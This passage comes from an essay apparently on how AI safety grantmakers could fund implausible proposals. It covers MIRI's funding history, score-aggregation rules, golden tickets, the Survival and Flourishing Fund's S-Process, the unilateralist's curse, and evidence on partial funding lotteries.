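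MIRI's broader verdict came later, when its chief executive, Bourgon (2024), wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the field had made little progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI". The organisation had made policy and communications its priorities in 2023. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) described alignment research, including its own, as having gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". A year later, it was supporting only a small amount of such research in-house (MIRI, 2025). One team was campaigning to alert the public to the danger, and another was working out how governments could halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's 2026 updates include news analysis and a policy memo on China.

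MIRI had become pessimistic about the whole field, including the approaches the reviewers preferred, and thought most other researchers were avoiding the central difficulties, so it was not conceding that the reviewers had been right.

Other researchers have continued to work on agent foundations, but with little money. A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* reported that several former MIRI researchers still had no institution to work in and had received only small amounts from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. There is also little sign that the theory has helped to align current AI. Commenting on *What just happened*, a retrospective of alignment research, an early contributor to the field wrote in August 2026 that agent foundations had little connection to the AI systems being developed and was "only" a very enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy. Others replied that hardly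 anyone had seriously tried to build such a theory of intelligence, and that physics had also looked hopelessly messy before Newton. These are the opinions of a few insiders, and nobody in the discussion gave an example of an AI developer using the work.

The reviewers predicted that MIRI's theory would be especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came through deep learning by 2036. Their forecast about deep learning has done well so far. Today's leading systems all use it. Bourgon reports that most of MIRI's own researchers answered a poll in late 2023, and their median forecast was nine years until AI with general human-level abilities, or about 2032. The theory could still prove useful in the ten years left before 2036.

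However, the main disagreement was about how much the field needed the kind of theory MIRI wanted, not about the forecast. Soares had already accepted that the first very capable systems would probably not be well understood, and thought this would make them extremely dangerous. It's still unclear whether people can make deep-learning systems safe without such a theory. If they can't, the reviewers will have been right that people would not use it, but wrong about how much the field needed it.

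The reviewers may also have paid too little attention to harm from projects they found plausible. The second post in the same series, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, argues that alignment researchers did much to make AI more powerful and helped the three leading companies move towards human-level AI. Others responded to the first post that more capable AI was easier to build than safer AI, so it is hard to know whether a different approach would have done better. Research on current systems is more likely than abstract theory to produce something useful, and therefore to help a company build a more powerful model. A grantmaker should therefore ask about harm even when every reviewer likes the proposal.

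### Funding the person and not the idea

A grantmaker may think an idea will probably fail and still want to support the person who had it. An evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund explained this in a public exchange with an applicant who had proposed training one language model to explain another model's internal workings to a third. The evaluator thought the project was very unlikely to work, but that the applicant might learn enough from it to become a better long-term contributor to alignment research. The decision therefore depended mainly on whether the applicant meant to stay in the field, which the applicant could not promise.

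Another commenter would have funded the project, arguing that an applicant who follows promising ideas and is honest about future plans is the sort of person the field needs, and would probably stay if the work went well. The evaluator replied that regularly funding hopeless projects by people with no long-term interest in safety would attract grifters. But the evaluator set no minimum chance of success, since a 1% chance of something really great could be worth funding when a 10% chance of a small improvement might not be.

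Open Philanthropy also based much of its case for the first MIRI grant on MIRI's people. It admired how early they had recognised the alignment problem and expected them to do more good in ways it could not predict. MIRI did later change course completely, and its book on superintelligence became a bestseller in 2025. Whether that was a good return on the grant depends largely on whether one agrees with MIRI about the danger. General support at least left MIRI's leaders free to abandon a failing programme, which might have been harder with a grant tied to it.

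A funder that wants to support a person should record that as the reason for the grant and judge it by what the person learns and does next. Otherwise it may count a failed project as a wasted grant, or come to see the idea as more promising than it first did. It should also ask what the applicant would do if the idea failed in the first six months. It shouldn't rely on reputation instead, since Japanese funding panels were already more likely to back novel ideas from senior researchers. If the applicant is unknown, the funder could look at their earlier work, however small, or at how they respond to the strongest objection.

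## Choosing a rule for combining split opinions

Reviewers may still disagree after they have explained their objections and read the applicant's answers. The grantmaker then needs a rule for turning several scores into one decision. Suppose five reviewers score four proposals from 1 to 9, where 9 is best, and the grantmaker has money for two of the proposals.

| Proposal | Scores | Mean | Variance | Mean plus 0.1 × variance | Top score |
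|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 0 | 7.00 | 7 |
| B | 8, 7, 7, 6, 6 | 6.8 | 0.56 | 6.86 | 8 |
| C | 9, 9, 6, 5, 4 | 6.6 | 4.24 | 7.02 | 9 |
| D | 9, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 3.6 | 7.44 | 4.34 | 9 |

The variance is the average squared distance between the scores and their mean, so it grows as reviewers disagree more. A funder that ranks proposals by their mean will choose A and B. If it adds 0.1 points to the mean for each unit of variance, it will choose C and A. If it follows a champion rule and funds any proposal that received a 9, it will choose C and D.

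D is the only one of the four that most reviewers find implausible, and only the champion rule funds it. A bonus for disagreement mainly helps proposals like C, which already have a good mean. For D to win a place, the bonus would have to be about 0.47 points per unit of variance. With a bonus that large, if one of the reviewers who gave D a 2 lowered that score to a 1, D's total would rise from 7.1 to 7.3, which is absurd.

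### What scientists do with disagreement

The figure of 0.1 comes from Carson and colleagues, who asked scientists with recent NIH grants how they would use a panel's scores. In the main experiment, 313 scientists each ranked four sets of four projects by funding priority. The titles and abstracts came from real grants, but the researchers made up the scores, 30 for each project, so they could vary the mean and variance separately.

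The mean mattered far more than disagreement. Participants were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a project when its mean was one standard deviation higher, and a one-standard-deviation increase in variance added 1.8 percentage points. Carson and colleagues conclude that participants would accept a mean 0.1 points lower in return for one more unit of variance. However, 0.1 is also the ratio of the two effects, which they estimated in standard deviations. The projects' means appear to have varied less than their variances, so the trade-off in ordinary points may be smaller. In the example, C would rank below B again if the bonus were less than about 0.05.

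Participants gave more weight to disagreement when a project was close to their own research. Variance had about 10% as much weight as the mean for projects at an average distance, 16% for those one standard deviation closer, and almost none for those one standard deviation further away. The effect of closeness was clear only among participants who said they always opened the abstracts, as one would expect if it came from understanding the projects. In the medical experiment, however, evaluators gave lower scores to work near their own. Experts close to a proposal may find more faults in it but worry less when other reviewers are divided.

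In a second experiment, 250 other scientists chose four projects out of ten and then learned that they could afford only three. The project they dropped tended to have a lower mean score, and more disagreement among its scores, than the three they kept. When they could afford five, they showed no preference for adding a disputed project. A larger budget alone may therefore not get disputed proposals funded.

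Carson and colleagues then applied these preferences to four sets of scores, including those from the two competitions that Lane and colleagues studied. The average participant's preferences changed 4–6% of the funded projects, and those of close experts changed about 10%. In a round of 60 grants, that would be about three replacements for the average participant and six for close experts, all near the funding line. Participants did not particularly favor projects whose reviewers split into two camps. They did favor projects with a few high scores above a middling group, but D's mean is so far below the others that this preference would be very unlikely to get it funded.

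The study measured participants' preferences, and nobody carried out the projects to see whether the disputed ones did better. The participants were not spending real money, and only 9% of the scientists contacted completed the study. Carson and colleagues say that the ideal test would assign applications at random to different rules and follow the grants for many years. The NIH wouldn't give researchers the individual scores for past grants, which might have shown whether disputed projects led to more breakthroughs.

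A small panel also gives a poor estimate of disagreement. In the medical experiment, scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points after adjustments. If five reviewers' scores differed only by chance, with that standard deviation, their variance could easily be anywhere from 0.3 to 6.4. The bonus would then range from almost nothing to about 0.6 points, three times the gap between A and B. Carson and colleagues mention a more modest use of variance, breaking ties between proposals with the same mean, which seems about right for panels of three to five.

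### Golden tickets

A golden ticket is a more direct way to fund a proposal like D. *Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) describes it as an option that each reviewer can use once per call to choose a proposal for direct funding, in the hope that reviewers will use it on risky, original or niche work.

One argument for tickets is that a single bad review can keep a good proposal from being funded. Carson and colleagues cite a study by Jerrim and de Vries (2020), in which one negative review cut the chance of funding from about 55% to about 25%, even for proposals that other reviewers rated highly. In Carson and colleagues' own study, low scores reduced a project's chances by about as much as equally high scores raised them. Even so, when there are few reviewers, one low score has a large effect on an ordinary average. Scores of 8, 8 and 2 average only 6, and discussion may lower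 the two 8s.

The Danish Villum Foundation uses tickets in Villum Experiment, a programme for unorthodox research in science and engineering. Three members of a 21-person panel independently rate each anonymous application, according to the foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025). The foundation ranks applications by these ratings, but each reviewer can also use one ticket as a decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund every application that receives one. A final check of applicants' CVs can still disqualify a proposal.

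Researchers have studied the programme since its early years, but there seems to be no evidence yet on whether the decisive votes picked good projects. Aarhus University's *A study of the influence of blind peer review* announced a project on the programme and listed the golden ticket among the programme's key features. *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions* describes the university's later interviews with 24 grant recipients about whether the programme encouraged risk-taking. Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider (2025), in *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review*, compared the success of women and men. They describe funding as depending only on the combined ratings, omitting the decisive vote. Villum could learn a lot by comparing the projects that needed a decisive vote with those that won on their ratings.

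Tickets cannot help a proposal that no reviewer strongly supports. The Volkswagen Foundation's *give chance chance* mentions this problem in its Experiment! programme, where some niche subjects had no strong advocate among the reviewers. The foundation tried a lottery, which doesn't require an advocate. A funder could also give tickets to its staff. Reformers have proposed this for the NIH, and programme directors at ARPA-E, the US agency for risky energy research, can already choose proposals that reviewers scored badly.

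Limiting each reviewer to one ticket has two advantages over funding every proposal that gets a 9. If a 9 guaranteed a grant, reviewers would have a reason to give a 9 to every proposal they liked. With a single ticket, they have to decide which proposal deserves it most. The limit also caps what the funder can spend this way, at £4.5 million for ten reviewers and grants of £450,000.

Whether the money is well spent depends on how well reviewers' enthusiasm separates good implausible proposals from bad ones. Suppose five reviewers each read 1,000 implausible proposals, of which 20 are worth funding. Each reviewer loves 5% of the bad proposals and 10% of the good ones, independently of the others. At least one reviewer would love about 222 of the 980 bad proposals and 8 of the 20 good ones. Funding all 230 would cost about £12.6 million for each good project, compared with £22.5 million if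 the funder chose at random. If each reviewer loved 30% of the good proposals instead, the cost would fall to about £6.4 million.

A champion's support can be useful evidence even when the champion is usually wrong, provided reviewers are more likely to champion a good long shot than a bad one. Nobody seems to have measured whether this is true of AI safety reviewers. If they are equally likely to champion either, a champion rule is more complicated than choosing at random and no more accurate.

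### How the S-Process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives each of its evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, something like a budget of golden tickets. Its procedure is called the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains the main steps:

1. For each application, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do after the applicant has received a given amount. The fund calls this a marginal value function.
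2. The recommenders discuss the applications, vote on which ones to discuss further, and revise their curves until the last meeting.
3. A computer program takes the recommenders in turn. At each turn it gives some of one recommender's money to the application that this person's curves rate highest at that point.
4. The funder draws similar curves for deferring to each recommender, which affect how much money each one directs.
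5. The funder can adjust the final amounts.

Suppose one of six recommenders values the first $100,000 for an odd project at 9 per dollar, and the other five value it at zero. All six value a familiar project at 3. The odd project averages 1.5, so a committee that averaged their valuations would fund the familiar one first. In the S-Process, the recommender who favors the odd project funds it on their first turn. The other five can argue against it but cannot vote to block it.

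In 2024 the fund added a synthetic mean recommender, a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of everyone else's. It allocates a small part of the budget according to the group's average opinion. The fund also divided its twelve human recommenders into a Main Track of six, a Freedom Track of three for work on protecting liberty and autonomy, and a Fairness Track of three for work on sharing AI's benefits and power more widely. Recommenders in every track could consider all eligible applications.

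The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists how much each track gave to every successful applicant, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund published the same breakdown in 2025. One recipient in both years was the Topos Institute, a mathematical research organisation:

| Source of money | Total, 2024 | To Topos, 2024 | Total, 2025 | To Topos, 2025 |
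|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $11.78 million | $0 | $14.97 million | $7,000 |
| Freedom Track | $3.29 million | $213,000 | $13.99 million | $211,000 |
| Fairness Track | $2.26 million | $0 | $1.80 million | $0 |
| Synthetic mean | $1.69 million | $0 | $3.58 million | $2,000 |

In both years the support of one small group was enough for a grant of more than $200,000. The other recommenders did not necessarily think Topos was hopeless. The synthetic mean had much less money than the Main Track, so Topos may have only narrowly missed getting some of it in 2024. Recommenders may also leave an applicant to colleagues who are already funding it. Of the 80 organisations in the 2024 list, 36 got money from a single track and nothing from the synthetic mean. One was MATS, a well-known training programme for alignment researchers, which received $639,000 from the Main Track.

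Public disendorsement is better evidence of real opposition. A recommender who strongly objects to a grant can have the fund mark it with an asterisk, but the grant still goes ahead. In 2024 the Charter Cities Institute got two asterisks and $119,000, all from the Freedom Track. In 2025 the company Ovelle Bio got two asterisks and $667,000, including $108,000 from the synthetic mean. A proposal can evidently have strong opponents and still do well on average, so a funder that looks only at the mean may miss them.

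The 2025 round also shows how much the outcome depends on the funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but the track's three recommenders directed almost $14 million. MIRI, whose research Open Philanthropy's reviewers had doubted, received $1,561,000 of its $1,607,000 from that track and nothing from the synthetic mean. Most of this was a promise to match other people's donations. The Main Track's small contribution is hard to interpret because two of its six recommenders, Bourgon and Soares, were from MIRI and presumably could not fund it.

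Recommenders therefore have an incentive to please the funder. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, a 2026 essay, argues that they compete for influence by recommending what the funder will feel happy to fund. A recommender who favours an unusual proposal may keep quiet about it to avoid losing money for everything else on their list. Oliver Habryka, who was building another S-Process system, replied that recommenders with different views criticise each other's evaluations, whereas a foundation's staff tend to present a united front to the funder. Both could be true, since open criticism may expose weak proposals while competition for money discourages strange ones.

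An enthusiast also has to notice the proposal. The 2026 round had about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before. One recommender complains in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the fund asked recommenders to spend an hour glancing at all the proposals, or about 18 seconds on each. This recommender read no application in full. The fund replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and that they divided up the detailed evaluations. Even so, a proposal with an unfamiliar argument could easily lose its one potential champion at this stage.

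Recommenders can also get their curves wrong. The same writer describes an experienced recommender whose curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The recommender changed them after the writer disagreed. A funder with a few dozen proposals could avoid most of these problems by giving each reviewer one ticket, but it would lose the S-Process's method for sizing grants.

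### When the enthusiast is wrong about harm

A champion can be wrong in a way that hurts other people. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several well-meaning people who can each launch a project without the others' consent. The most optimistic person decides whether it happens, so harmful projects go ahead too often, even if nobody is biased or selfish. If N people judge independently, and each has a chance p of wrongly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one approves it is

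P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten reviewers each have a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is about 40%. With three reviewers, as in Villum Experiment, it is 14%. This chance rises very quickly as the errors in reviewers' estimates grow. In one of the paper's examples, the harm is as large as the typical error in a person's estimate, and with four people the chance of a mistake is already 50%.

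The formula also applies to useless projects. The limit on tickets caps the funder's losses on them, but not the harm a dangerous project could do to other people.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who can each launch a project alone should raise their standards for doing so. A reviewer's ticket makes a difference only if the proposal would otherwise lose, so the reviewer should ask how good it would still seem if everyone else had judged it a mistake. Under the paper's assumptions, if only one person can launch a project, that person should go ahead if it looks better than doing nothing. If any of four people can launch it, each should go ahead only if it looks better than doing nothing by at least one standard deviation of their error in judging its value.

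If reviewers applied this caution to every kind of doubt, they would rarely use their tickets on implausible proposals. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much past progress came from people who defied most of their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes this concession and argues that critics should point to specific harms instead of appealing to a general rule of conformity.

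A funder could follow that advice by letting any reviewer veto a proposal for harm but not for implausibility. But Bostrom and colleagues show that a veto has the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic person then decides. If each of ten reviewers has an independent 5% chance of seeing a serious danger in a harmless proposal, at least one will veto it about 40% of the time.

Two other rules make fewer of these mistakes. A funder could require two objections, or let one objection pause the grant while a specialist examines it. The table assumes ten reviewers who judge independently and a specialist who is right 90% of the time:

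| What stops the grant | Harmless proposals stopped | Harmful proposals stopped if each reviewer has a 20% chance of seeing the danger | Harmful proposals stopped if each has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One objection | 40% | 89% | 99.9% |
| Two objections | 9% | 62% | 99% |
| One objection that a specialist upholds | 4% | 80% | 90% |

The specialist is the best compromise when dangers are hard to see. But if the possible harm is catastrophic, the funder should probably accept the single veto and its many false alarms. False alarms do less harm than they seem to, because a reviewer whose choice is vetoed can use the ticket on another proposal. If the reviewers all trained in the same place and overlook the same dangers, the figures for harmful proposals are too optimistic.

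Reviewers might use a harm veto against proposals they merely think will fail, by arguing that a hopeless project wastes talented people's time or embarrasses the field. The funder can reduce this by making them write down who would be hurt and how, and by ruling out wasted time and money as answers. The funder can also ask whether the danger would grow if the project succeeded. If it would, the objection isn't about implausibility. But an objection that assumes the method will fail can still be valid, because a safety test that doesn't work could persuade a company to release a dangerous model. Reviewers should answer the same questions about harm for popular proposals like A and B.

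Finally, if one funder rejects a proposal as dangerous, the applicant can apply to others, and only one of them has to miss the danger for the proposal to be funded. Funders should therefore tell each other about serious dangers they find, in confidence if the details could help someone cause harm. They have less reason to share a judgment that a proposal is implausible, because the next funder's reviewers might repeat it instead of judging for themselves.

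## When to draw lots

If nobody can tell good long shots from bad ones, a funder might as well choose among them at random. A growing number of funders now award some grants by lottery, but most use it to choose among proposals that reviewers already consider good, so it does little to help implausible ones.

### Who draws lots, and how

In a partial lottery, experts check the proposals and the funder draws lots among some or all of those that pass. The most common design is to set a minimum standard and draw from every proposal that meets it, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). The British Academy (the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences) and the Health Research Council of New Zealand both do this. Other funders draw only to break ties. The Swiss National Science Foundation funds the best proposals, rejects the worst,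 and draws lots only when its reviewers cannot choose between those near the funding line. In a full lottery, every eligible application would have the same chance.

*Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) names eight funders that use partial lotteries and none that uses a full lottery. None of the eight specialises in AI safety, and the selection procedures described earlier for AI safety funders do not include a lottery.

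### Arguments for a draw

*Research Funding* (Fang and Casadevall, 2016) proposed a partial lottery for the NIH. Reviewers would sort applications into those with merit and those without, and a computer would draw the winners from the first group. If the agency had money for 10% of applications, the best 20–30% might enter the draw. Losing applications could be entered again four months later without changes. The main aim was fairness, since a reviewer's prejudice about an applicant cannot affect a random choice. Fang and Casadevall also expected the agency to save money, because panels would no longer meet to argue over rankings.

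Other advocates hope that lotteries will help unusual ideas. *Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin, 2018) notes that three early schemes, two in New Zealand and one at Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, were all meant to encourage novel research. A draw gives conventional and novel entries the same chance, so it helps a novel proposal only if reviewers think it good enough to enter and would otherwise have ranked it below its rivals.

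A third argument for drawing lots is that applicants would waste less effort. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) uses a mathematical model in which applicants put more work into their proposals as competition increases. When there are more good projects than grants, much of this work only affects which good projects win. Screening out the weak projects and drawing lots among the rest would save some of this work. The paper found no real-world comparison to test this against.

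### Deciding what counts as a tie

In the Swiss foundation's first trial, panels looked at the scores and judged by eye which proposals were tied. They found this hard when the scores had no obvious gap. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, describe the statistical method that the foundation developed to replace it. A model estimates the true quality of each proposal, and how uncertain that estimate is, after allowing for harsh and generous reviewers. It then calculates an expected rank:

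ER_i = 1 + Σ Pr(θ_i ≤ θ_k)

Here θ_i is the true quality of proposal i, and the sum runs over every other proposal k. Suppose proposal A has a 90% chance of being better than B and a 95% chance of being better than C, while B has a 60% chance of being better than C. A's expected rank is 1 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 1.15. The same calculation gives 2.3 for B and 2.55 for C. With money for two grants, a funder could choose A and draw lots between B and C for the other grant.

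The model also gives each proposal a range that has a 50% chance of containing its true rank. Proposals whose range overlaps the funding line can enter a draw. Heyard and colleagues tried this on five fellowship panels from 2020. Three panels needed no draw, and in each of the other two, four proposals would have entered a draw for two places. The foundation chose 50% rather than a wider range partly for political reasons, to keep the draws small.

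Even so, there is a sharp cutoff for entering the lottery. Goldberg and colleagues tested several lottery designs on real scores from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss foundation. Changing one review by one point could change a proposal's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points. They suggest making the odds rise steadily with the score, so that a slightly better review raises a proposal's chance only slightly. In one of their examples, four proposals compete for two places and get chances of 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%.

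### Results from the British Academy

The British Academy began a trial of partial randomisation in 2022, in a scheme that awards small research grants. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the pool of applicants has grown by about 70%. The latest round attracted more than 1,100 applications, compared with about 600 before the change. About 60% of applications pass the quality check in each round and enter the draw.

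Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage made up 13% of applicants before the trial and won 11% of awards. They now make up 19% of applicants and win 17% of awards. Most of that gain came from the change in who applied. Had their success rate relative to other applicants stayed the same, they would have won about 16% of awards. The new selection method therefore accounts for about one of the six extra percentage points, and rounding could explain even that. The draw gives everyone who passes the check the same chance, so the remaining gap between their shares of applications and awards must come from the check or from luck.

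The draw may still have attracted the new applicants. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compares the scheme with two of the academy's fellowship programmes before and after the switch. It estimates that the switch brought in about 500 more applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers.

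The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because the grants last up to two years and it needs more time to study the research they produce. The results so far show who applies and who wins, but not whether the funded work is better or worse.

### Smaller effects elsewhere

In 2023, the UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) introduced a scheme that lets it draw lots among highly competitive proposals just below the top tier. According to NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025), the gap in success rates between white applicants and those from other ethnic groups fell from about 16 percentage points under earlier schemes to about 9 under this one, a change that could be due to chance. NERC also calculated the results of other possible draws from the same pool. A typical draw would have left a gap of about 12 points, so nearly half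 of the apparent improvement came from luck in the draw.

NERC then simulated wider draws. Even a draw that included every fundable proposal could have done little to narrow the gaps, because much of the difference arose when reviewers sorted proposals into bands. None of the handful of applicants under 30 ranked high enough to enter the actual draw. After running its own simulations and trials, the UK Metascience Unit argues that the evidence is insufficient to call partial lotteries highly effective.

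The Volkswagen Foundation's Experiment! programme provides the most direct comparison of reviewers' choices with random ones. *The experimental research funder's handbook* describes how it worked from 2017. A jury identified the scientifically sound proposals and picked 15 to 20 favourites, which the foundation funded. Staff then put all the sound proposals, favourites included, into a bingo drum and drew the same number again. If a favourite came up, they did not draw a replacement, so the extra grants all went to proposals the jury had not picked.

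Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that 60% of the projects in each group led to publications, and that the two groups produced similar numbers of patents. But the foundation funded only 117 projects in these rounds, so if about half were chosen by lottery, the true publication rates could still differ by up to 18 percentage points. Publications are also a poor measure of a programme that accepts failure as a useful result.

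### A randomised trial of the money itself

When a funder draws lots, the losers form a fair comparison group for the winners. Barnett (2016), in *Funding by lottery*, urged funders to use this comparison to study what their grants achieve, but warned that it might take at least a decade to collect enough data.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support potentially transformative health research at an early stage. These draws made a small randomised trial possible. For an average of 3.8 years, researchers followed 88 applicants who had passed the council's check and then won or lost the draw. The winners published about 5% fewer papers than the losers and received about 6% more citations, but neither difference was distinguishable from chance. The plausible range was 33% fewer to 39% more for papers, and 21% fewer to 43% more for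 citations.

The trial found no effect of funding, but it was too small to rule out a substantial one. The 7% increase in publications that Jacob and Lefgren found for much larger NIH grants is well within the range of effects the trial could not rule out. Applicants who lost one draw could enter another, which complicated the analysis. The trial also compared people with and without a grant, so it cannot show whether drawing lots picks better projects than ranking does.

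### What the entry check lets through

A lottery can help only the proposals that reach the draw. Experiment! received an average of about 630 applications per round, and according to the handbook, 45 to 85 reached the draw. Fang and Casadevall expected reviewers to remove proposals that were "simply infeasible" before any draw. When the University of Leeds tried a partial lottery for an internal fund, reviewers answered six yes-or-no questions about each proposal. A proposal needed a yes on whether its aims were clear and achievable, according to *A partially randomised approach to internal funding allocation* (Davies and Ingram, 2023). A reviewer who expects a project to fail will answer no, which keeps the project out of the draw.

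At this stage, a funder could check only whether the applicants are competent, whether the work is safe, and whether anyone has demonstrated a fatal flaw. Under an ordinary feasibility check, low scores from the four imaginary sceptics would keep the new optimiser at Stanford out of the draw. One of them doubts that it will perform well on large models, and another sees no reason why predictable training would make models safer. Both have made predictions without demonstrating a flaw, so their doubts would not exclude the proposal under the narrower check. The applicants would still have to show that they have enough engineers, and someone who can follow the mathematics would have to check it.

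The cost is that many bad proposals get in too. Suppose a funder receives 800 applications and can afford 60 grants. Reviewers find 100 of the proposals plausible, and 20 of those are worth funding. Of the 700 they find implausible, 14 are worth funding. The narrower check admits all 100 plausible proposals and half of the implausible ones, including 12 of the 14 good ones. On average, the draws would turn out like this:

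| Who enters the draw | Proposals entered | Share worth funding | Implausible proposals funded | Good projects funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible proposals only | 100 | 20% | 0 | 12 |
| All that pass the narrower check | 450 | 7% | 47 | 4 |
| Everyone (a full lottery) | 800 | 4% | 53 | 3 |
| Plausible proposals for 54 grants, implausible ones that pass the narrower check for 6 | 100 and 350 | 20% and 3% | 6 | 11 |

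With a single draw, the narrower check more than quadruples the number of proposals admitted and cuts the number of good projects funded by two-thirds. Separate draws for plausible and implausible proposals reduce this loss. Each grant moved to the implausible group has about a 3.4% chance of funding a good project instead of a 20% chance, so the move is worthwhile only if a good implausible project is worth at least about six times as much as a good plausible one. If the funder drew from all 700 implausible proposals without the check, a good implausible project would have to be worth at least ten times as much.

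These numbers are invented, but they show why the check has to remove bad proposals at a higher rate than good ones. The wording of the check also matters. At Leeds, one reviewer who was unsure how to answer hoped that some proposals would still get a chance through the draw. Another noticed that every proposal let through reduced the chances of the rest. A funder that wants implausible proposals in the draw should tell reviewers that a proposal enters unless they can write down the flaw.

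### Lost information

A draw discards any information the scores contain about the proposals in it, as James Coe objects in *Metascience comes of age*. Two applications whose scores differ by 0.2 of a mark presumably differ in some way, and a funder who ignores that gap could just as well ignore a gap of a whole mark.

A small difference in scores is very weak evidence of which proposal is better. If three reviewers score each proposal and vary as much as those in the medical experiment, a proposal that averages 0.2 points more than another has at most a 56% chance of being the better one. A lead of a whole point raises that to at most 76%, which is worth using. So a funder that draws lots only between proposals with close scores loses almost nothing, but one that draws among all proposals above a low standard will sometimes choose a weak proposal over a clearly stronger one.

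Evidence from machine learning suggests that reviewers' scores are useful even among rejected work. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) studied 10,625 papers rejected by a leading conference and compared ways of choosing which to accept if there were extra places, testing several numbers of places. Choosing the papers with the highest average scores led to more citations over the next two years than drawing lots did. Choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, as a golden ticket is meant to do, did about as well as a lottery when the extra places equalled 10% of the papers accepted that year.

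Wang studied finished papers rather than proposals, and could trace later citations for only about 70% of the eligible ones. Wang also drew from all the eligible rejected papers, whereas funders usually draw from proposals that have passed a check. For implausible proposals, though, a draw from the rejected pile is the relevant comparison. Wang's result suggests that a funder with money for a few more projects should start with its runners-up. But reviewers found most of the runners-up fairly plausible, so funding them would seldom help the proposals reviewers thought hopeless. Goldberg's graded odds would keep some of the information in the scores, and would give those proposals a small chance if the funder set the cutoff below their scores.

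### Floods of applications

A lottery can attract many more applicants, as the British Academy found. About 60% of its 1,100 applications pass, so each draw includes about 660 proposals, more than the academy used to receive in total. The assessors have more work than before unless they now spend about 45% less time on each application. The Volkswagen Foundation found that its draw spared the jury some difficult choices but did not reduce the overall workload.

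Applications are less likely to surge if the draw is small. The Swiss foundation saw no increase during its pilot, in which only 12 of 296 proposals entered a draw. Leeds received 31 applications, down from 35 the year before. A funder that opens its draw to implausible proposals should expect something closer to the academy's experience, or worse, since applicants can now use a language model to write a competent-looking proposal in minutes. The funder could allow one application per person, as Fang and Casadevall suggest, refuse repeat applications, as the Volkswagen Foundation did, or limit the number from each institution, as NERC does. These limits would also make it harder to keep entering the same weak idea until it wins.

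### Legitimacy with donors

Donors may object that they pay grantmakers to use their judgment, but funders that have tried lotteries report less trouble than they feared. The Volkswagen Foundation received no complaints from applicants, according to DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025). *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) surveyed applicants to New Zealand's health council. According to Wang, about twice as many favoured the lottery as opposed it. Support was higher among those who had won money, according to Campus Morning Mail's *Research life's a lottery*.

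Most of this evidence comes from small schemes and from people who had reason to be pleased. The Volkswagen Foundation's evaluators surveyed only successful applicants, and even among them 56% worried that a draw might select lower-quality projects. Dagmar Simon, one of the evaluators, told Knoke that winners suffered no stigma mainly because the foundation is so well respected, and that people would probably have reacted differently to a less well-known funder. At Leeds, four of the applicants who answered a survey, including two who had won grants, were not at all convinced by the reasons for the draw.

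An AI safety funder that depends on one or two donors should get their agreement before it announces a draw. It can explain that it would otherwise reject these proposals, that each has passed a check for competence and harm, and how much money is at stake. The Swiss foundation says "drawing lots" rather than "lottery", which reminds people of gambling. The funder should also promise in advance to accept the result, because a donor who can ask for another draw until a favourite wins is still choosing the grants. Leeds, by contrast, planned to repeat its draw if the winners' diversity caused concern.

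## What programmes built for risky research have produced

A funder that doesn't want to choose at random can copy programmes set up to take risks. Some choose excellent scientists and let them decide what to work on, while others let one well-informed official overrule the reviewers. Economists and policy researchers have studied a leading example of each, and one reviewer has looked up what became of some early AI safety grants.

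### Capecchi's third project

In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them, which built on Capecchi's earlier work. They unanimously opposed the third, a method for altering a chosen gene in mammalian cells, because they thought the new DNA had almost no chance of finding its matching sequence. The NIH funded the application but strongly advised Capecchi to drop the third project. Capecchi put almost all the effort into it instead, and within four years had strong evidence that it could work. When the NIH renewed the grant, the reviewers' critique began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 2007.

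*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) begins with this story. Like Karikó's, it doesn't show how often such projects succeed, but it does show one way an implausible project can get money. The reviewers approved the grant for other work, and nobody stopped Capecchi from changing the plan. Capecchi took a risk, since the NIH would have ended the funding if the gamble had produced nothing in time. Azoulay and colleagues wanted to know whether scientists take more of these risks when they are penalised less for failure.

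### The Howard Hughes investigators

They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US non-profit that appoints leading biomedical scientists as "investigators" and pays for their research at their own universities. Its terms are very different from those of a standard NIH grant:

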